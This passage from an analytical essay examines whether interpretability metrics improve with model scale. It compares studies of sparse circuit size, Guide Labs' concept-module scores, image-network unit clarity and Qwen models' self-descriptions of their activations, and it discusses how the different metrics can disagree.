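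"Larger" has an unusual meaning here, because nearly all the extra parameters are zeros. Suppose a model has 10,000 units and a million non-zero weights, an average of 100 per unit. If the number of units grows to 40,000 and the number of non-zero weights stays the same, the average falls to 25. A circuit with the same number of units will then tend to have fewer edges, even if people find its mechanism no easier to follow. Developers usually make models larger by adding non-zero weights, and Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions of these while preserving interpretability remains a challenge.

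The direction of the trend also depends on what grows. Training on more text lowered the models' loss but generally made their circuits larger. Judged by circuit size, interpretability would therefore appear to improve with width and worsen with more training data. In a plot against training compute, which rises with both, the slope would depend on how the researchers had divided the compute between them.

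The search program also affects the count. Gao and colleagues retuned it for every model and task, using 256 runs each time, and it found much smaller circuits than a simpler method did. A wider model has more possible circuits, so with the same number of runs, the search may miss the smallest one more often.

They call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, and they checked by hand whether people could follow three of the circuits, which took about one researcher-day each. The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later part of the model copies the second unit's signal to the place where the string closes.

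The circuit for nested lists determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close too many brackets, and a very long list should dilute the average until the model closes too few. Both errors occurred, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers could predict failures they had not yet seen, which is much better evidence of understanding than a low edge count. But they chose the three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and all three came from only two models, so this work can't establish that people understand wider models better.

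Gao and colleagues also tried a second automatic measure. They restricted each activation in a circuit to two values, because a part that is either on or off is easier to describe than one whose exact strength matters, and then measured the loss on the task. Models with more non-zero weights generally did better on this measure, whereas models with fewer had smaller circuits. The two measures therefore tend to rank models of the same width in opposite orders, so these models fail the rank test for a single quantity. Models that differ only in width might pass it, since both measures tended to improve with width, but the results for the second measure were very noisy.

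### Four scores for models with built-in concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models with labelled concepts inside them, makes the broadest claim that interpretability improves with scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that four scores improve across three orders of magnitude of training compute.

In these models, a concept module sits between the last layer and the output. It rewrites the activation vector as

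$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 labelled concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions for a larger number of concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The company's own software labelled the training text with the concepts. Each of the four scores measures something about this module.

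| Score | Vertical axis | Better | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting labelled concepts in a passage | Lower | Training minimises it |
| Independence loss | Overlap between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ | Lower | Training minimises it |
| Concept contribution | Share of the output scores that comes from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ | Higher | Training pushes $\varepsilon$ towards zero |
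| Known concept alignment | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of whether the words that a concept promotes match its label | Higher | No direct objective in the trend experiments |

Madsen and colleagues trained two families of models, one that predicts the next token and one, called a diffusion model, that fills in masked tokens. For each family and score, they fitted the curve

$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

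where $C$ is training compute and $e$ is the level that the score approaches as compute grows. The sign is plus for scores that fall and minus for scores that rise. $A$ sets the distance from $e$ at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that distance shrinks. For concept contribution in the diffusion models, $e$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.134. Ten times as much compute multiplies the remaining distance by $10^{-0.134}$, or about 0.73. The curve predicts a contribution of 0.915 for a model as large as the company's Steerling-8B, and about 0.88 for one with a tenth of the compute.

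All four scores improved with compute in both families. Curves based on compute alone had $R^2$ values between 0.49 and 0.75, so compute accounts for about half to three quarters of the variation between models. The fit was better for curves that treat the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately ($R^2$ between 0.62 and 0.94). Madsen and colleagues used both sets of curves to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from those of the smaller diffusion models.

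| | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the predictions are close with either method. For the independence loss, Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the model did better than the compute curve predicted. But it did about 2.5 times worse than the other curve predicted, and that curve fits the small models' independence losses much better ($R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.75). The small models therefore don't reliably predict this score at 8 billion parameters.

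The measured values also come from a different recipe, since they match the model after an extra stage of training. In that stage, the company revised the independence loss and pushed the model harder to do without $\varepsilon$. Before that stage, the independence loss was 1.907, the contribution 0.851 and the alignment 3.730. The independence loss had risen sharply in the final third of the main run, to a peak of about 2.7, even though the model kept receiving more compute. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to schedules that hid more and more of the text and made the model rely increasingly on its own concept predictions. They had not seen this effect in their small trial runs.

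### Which model is better depends on the score

The separate effects of parameters and data matter more to the view that interpretability is a single quantity than the accuracy of any prediction does. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, alignment improved mainly with more training text, and contribution was in between. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a model half the size on twice as much text. The smaller model's concepts will tend to match their labels better, but it will tend to detect concepts less well and separate them less cleanly than the larger model.

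Madsen and colleagues conclude that no split of a fixed budget is best for all four scores. Because the models share a developer, a design and a set of concepts, this is unusually clean evidence that different measures of interpretability can rank the same networks differently. Some comparisons are still possible, since a model with many more parameters and much more training text could beat a small one on all four scores.

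A model that leads on all four scores may not be easier for a person to understand. Three of the scores track things that training rewards, and larger models usually get better at whatever their training rewards. The trends do show that these constraints were no harder to satisfy in larger models, which Guide Labs had good reason to check. The trends would be stronger evidence about how well people can understand the models if the scores had been independent of the training objectives.

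Concept contribution illustrates the difference. It counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so if labelled concepts supply 10% of a model's output scores, unlabelled concepts 80% and the remainder, $\varepsilon$, 10%, the contribution is 0.9, even though most of the output comes from concepts that nobody has named. A developer could also get a perfect score by removing $\varepsilon$ from the model. Madsen and colleagues considered this but kept $\varepsilon$ because removing it reduced the model's capability too much.

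The two losses are hard to interpret without a baseline. If ten of the 33,000 concepts apply to a typical passage, a detector that ignores the passage and gives every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 has a concept loss of about 0.003. A loss of 0.002 might therefore be a large or a small improvement on guessing, depending on how common the concepts are. The independence loss is based on covariance, so it depends on the scale of the values as well as their correlation. Halving every value in $\hat u$ would cut the loss to a quarter without changing the correlation between the labelled and unlabelled concepts.

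Alignment is the most informative of the four metrics because nothing in the trend experiments trained the models directly to do well on it. Steerling-8B's later training did include practice at producing words typical of a concept, but the rating barely changed. The compute curve for diffusion models levels off at 3.92, only slightly above the 3.77 measured for Steerling-8B. The 90% interval for the plateau extends to 5, the top of the scale, so we can't tell from the small models whether the improvement is nearly over.

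A model can score well on automatic metrics and still respond poorly to steering. At the end of the main run, when contribution was 0.851 and alignment was 3.730, Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about chosen concepts by adding the concepts' directions to its activations. This produced the concepts somewhat more strongly than asking for them did, but the text was much less fluent, and some less common concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered. None of the four scores had revealed the problem, which extra training on steering reduced.

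The smallest models may also exaggerate the trend. All the models use the same list of concepts, so the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues think that this makes the smallest models use their parameters poorly and raises their loss on text. It could also lower their interpretability scores, in which case part of the improvement would come from the module taking up a smaller share of larger models.

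An ordinary language model has no concept module, so it can't be scored on these axes. The trends therefore don't show whether GPT or Claude models are becoming easier to understand, or whether Steerling-8B is easier to understand than they are. Guide Labs also designed the model, built the list of concepts and chose the scores, so it is reporting on its own product. Its report is more credible because it includes the rise in independence loss and the failures of steering, but another group should still repeat the measurements.

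### Image networks and the similarity of pictures

Automatic interpretability scores for image networks don't require a special module, so researchers can compare networks that other people trained for other reasons. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the forced-choice test from the earlier experiments by replacing the human participant with a network that judges how similar two images look. The score measures how well this network chooses the right image. They scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, far more than an experiment with people could cover, and found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units.

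The artificial participant compares the new photographs with both strongly and weakly activating examples. It may therefore benefit from the process of elimination, as people did, and the benefit may vary between networks.

*SemanticLens*, a set of tools for inspecting networks, uses a different score and gives a different picture. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the pictures that activate a unit most and crop them to the part that matters. Another network, such as CLIP, turns each cropped picture into a vector, so that pictures with similar content get similar vectors. If a unit has $n$ pictures with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, its clarity is the average similarity between pairs:

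$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Three pictures whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a clarity of 0.8. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would score lower because cats and cars have little in common. A polysemanticity score compares two groups of a unit's pictures, and a redundancy score measures how closely each unit resembles its nearest neighbour.

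Dreyer and colleagues asked more than 218 people to judge examples, and the correlation between their judgements and the automatic scores was above 0.74. They then compared the units in the second-to-last layer of well-known networks. Vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks (an older design that includes InceptionV1 and ResNet) were usually less interpretable. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet-18 has too few units for each concept to have its own. Larger networks such as ResNet-101 had more redundant units.

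Part of the rise in redundancy could come from the number of units alone. ResNet-18 has 512 units in that layer and ResNet-101 has 2,048. The redundancy score uses each unit's most similar neighbour, and the highest of 2,047 similarities will tend to exceed the highest of 511 even if the extra units are no more alike than the others. Calculating the score on random samples of 512 units from each network would test this.

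The two studies seem to disagree about how accuracy relates to interpretability. In the 2024 study, units tended to be less interpretable in more accurate networks, while Dreyer and colleagues found that units were less interpretable in less accurate convolutional networks. Both results could be true if designs differ, as these invented figures show.

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 70% | 0.50 |
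| Large convolutional network | 80% | 0.60 |
| Small vision transformer | 80% | 0.30 |
| Large vision transformer | 88% | 0.40 |

Clarity rises with accuracy within each design, but across all four networks the correlation is about −0.3, because the transformers are more accurate and less clear. Nobody has shown that this explains why the published studies disagree. The studies also used different scores and selected different layers.

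The two studies' results on training are harder to reconcile. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that accuracy and interpretability also moved in opposite directions while a network was training. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a more extensively trained version of ResNet-50. The first study followed a network over time and the second compared two finished networks with different training, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that more training has opposite effects.

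The low scores of vision transformers also call for caution. The cropping method that Dreyer and colleagues used for convolutional networks was not available for transformers, so they used a rougher approximation. If the rougher crops include more background, the pictures for a transformer unit could look less alike even if the unit is as specific as a convolutional one. Researchers could test this by using the rougher method on the convolutional networks.

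Training choices can change these scores even when the network's size stays the same. When Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-13 network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, its units became clearer but more redundant. Training with a penalty that kept most activations low improved the units on every score.

### Models that describe their own activations

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* comes closest to isolating the effect of model size, because its four models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, all belong to the Qwen-2.5 series.

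The researchers gave each model prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a topic, recorded an activation vector and subtracted the average over all topics. Without changing the rest of the model, they then trained an adapter, a simple function that converts this vector into an input that can take the place of a word. They put the converted vector in a new prompt and prompted the model to describe what the "word" meant. The vertical axis shows recall at 100, the share of new topics that rank among the 100 topics closest to the model's description of them, as measured by a separate network that compares texts.

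Every model scored below 2% without a trained adapter. When an adapter was used, scores rose with model size and had not levelled off at 72 billion parameters. In the control, the models described the topics directly without naming them. Control scores were higher at every size but stopped improving at an intermediate size, so the gap between the adapter and control scores narrowed. Larger models' greater knowledge of the topics therefore can't explain the whole rise. No other trend in this section has as good a control for larger models being more capable in general.

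But the reader grew along with the network. The 72-billion-parameter model might have clearer activations, or it might be better at working out what an unfamiliar "word" means. The control, in which the model describes a topic by name, can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't require the model to read an activation. The adapter also grew, from about 13 million parameters for the smallest model to 67 million for the largest, because it multiplies the vector by a square matrix with as many rows as the vector has entries.

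One way to separate the effects would be to use the same model as the reader for all four sizes, with an adapter for each. If scores still rose with size, that would be evidence that the activations had become easier to read. But a fixed reader could also bias the results. The paper cites work by Li and colleagues in which models explained themselves better than other models explained them, so a reader might interpret activations less well the more the network differed from the reader.

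The task is also narrow. Anyone who can see the prompt already knows the topic, so they learn nothing new about the network when it is recovered from an activation. A more useful experiment in the paper tests whether people can learn about a step that the model never writes down. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which it completed correctly without mentioning Plato. With a trained adapter, the model's descriptions of its own activations named the missing person or thing at least once for 91% of 500 such prompts, compared with 56% without training. The researchers tested only one model size, so there is no trend line for this experiment yet.

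### From a metric to a claim about networks

These trends support claims about a specific metric in a specific family of models. In OpenAI's sparse code models, circuits for 20 simple tasks shrink when layers get wider but the number of non-zero weights stays the same. In Guide Labs' models, four scores for the concept module improve with training compute. In the Qwen-2.5 series, larger models describe the topics of their own activations more accurately. A developer could use any of these findings to choose between designs.

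To conclude that larger networks are easier to understand, we would need evidence that people understand the networks better when the metric improves. The checks with people don't yet provide it. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits but didn't compare network sizes. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether their scores match people's judgements of examples, but a score that ranks examples well could still rank whole networks badly. Madsen and colleagues did a study with people on their list of concepts, but the list is the same at every network size, so the study can't explain or confirm a trend.

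We would also need different metrics to agree on the same networks. The five studies can't settle this because they measure different properties of different models, and some of the models had training that directly improved their scores. It seems feasible to test this directly, without new participants, by computing circuit size, the similarity of the passages that activate each feature, and the accuracy of self-descriptions at every model size in one series of ordinary language models, such as Pythia. The test would need to include versions with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found that one automatic score rose with model size in those too.

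If the metrics ranked the trained models in the same order, and the random versions showed no such pattern, it would make sense to fund a test of the trend with people. If the metrics ranked the trained models differently, researchers could still use each metric for its own purpose, but whether larger models counted as more interpretable would depend on which metric was chosen as the measure of interpretability.
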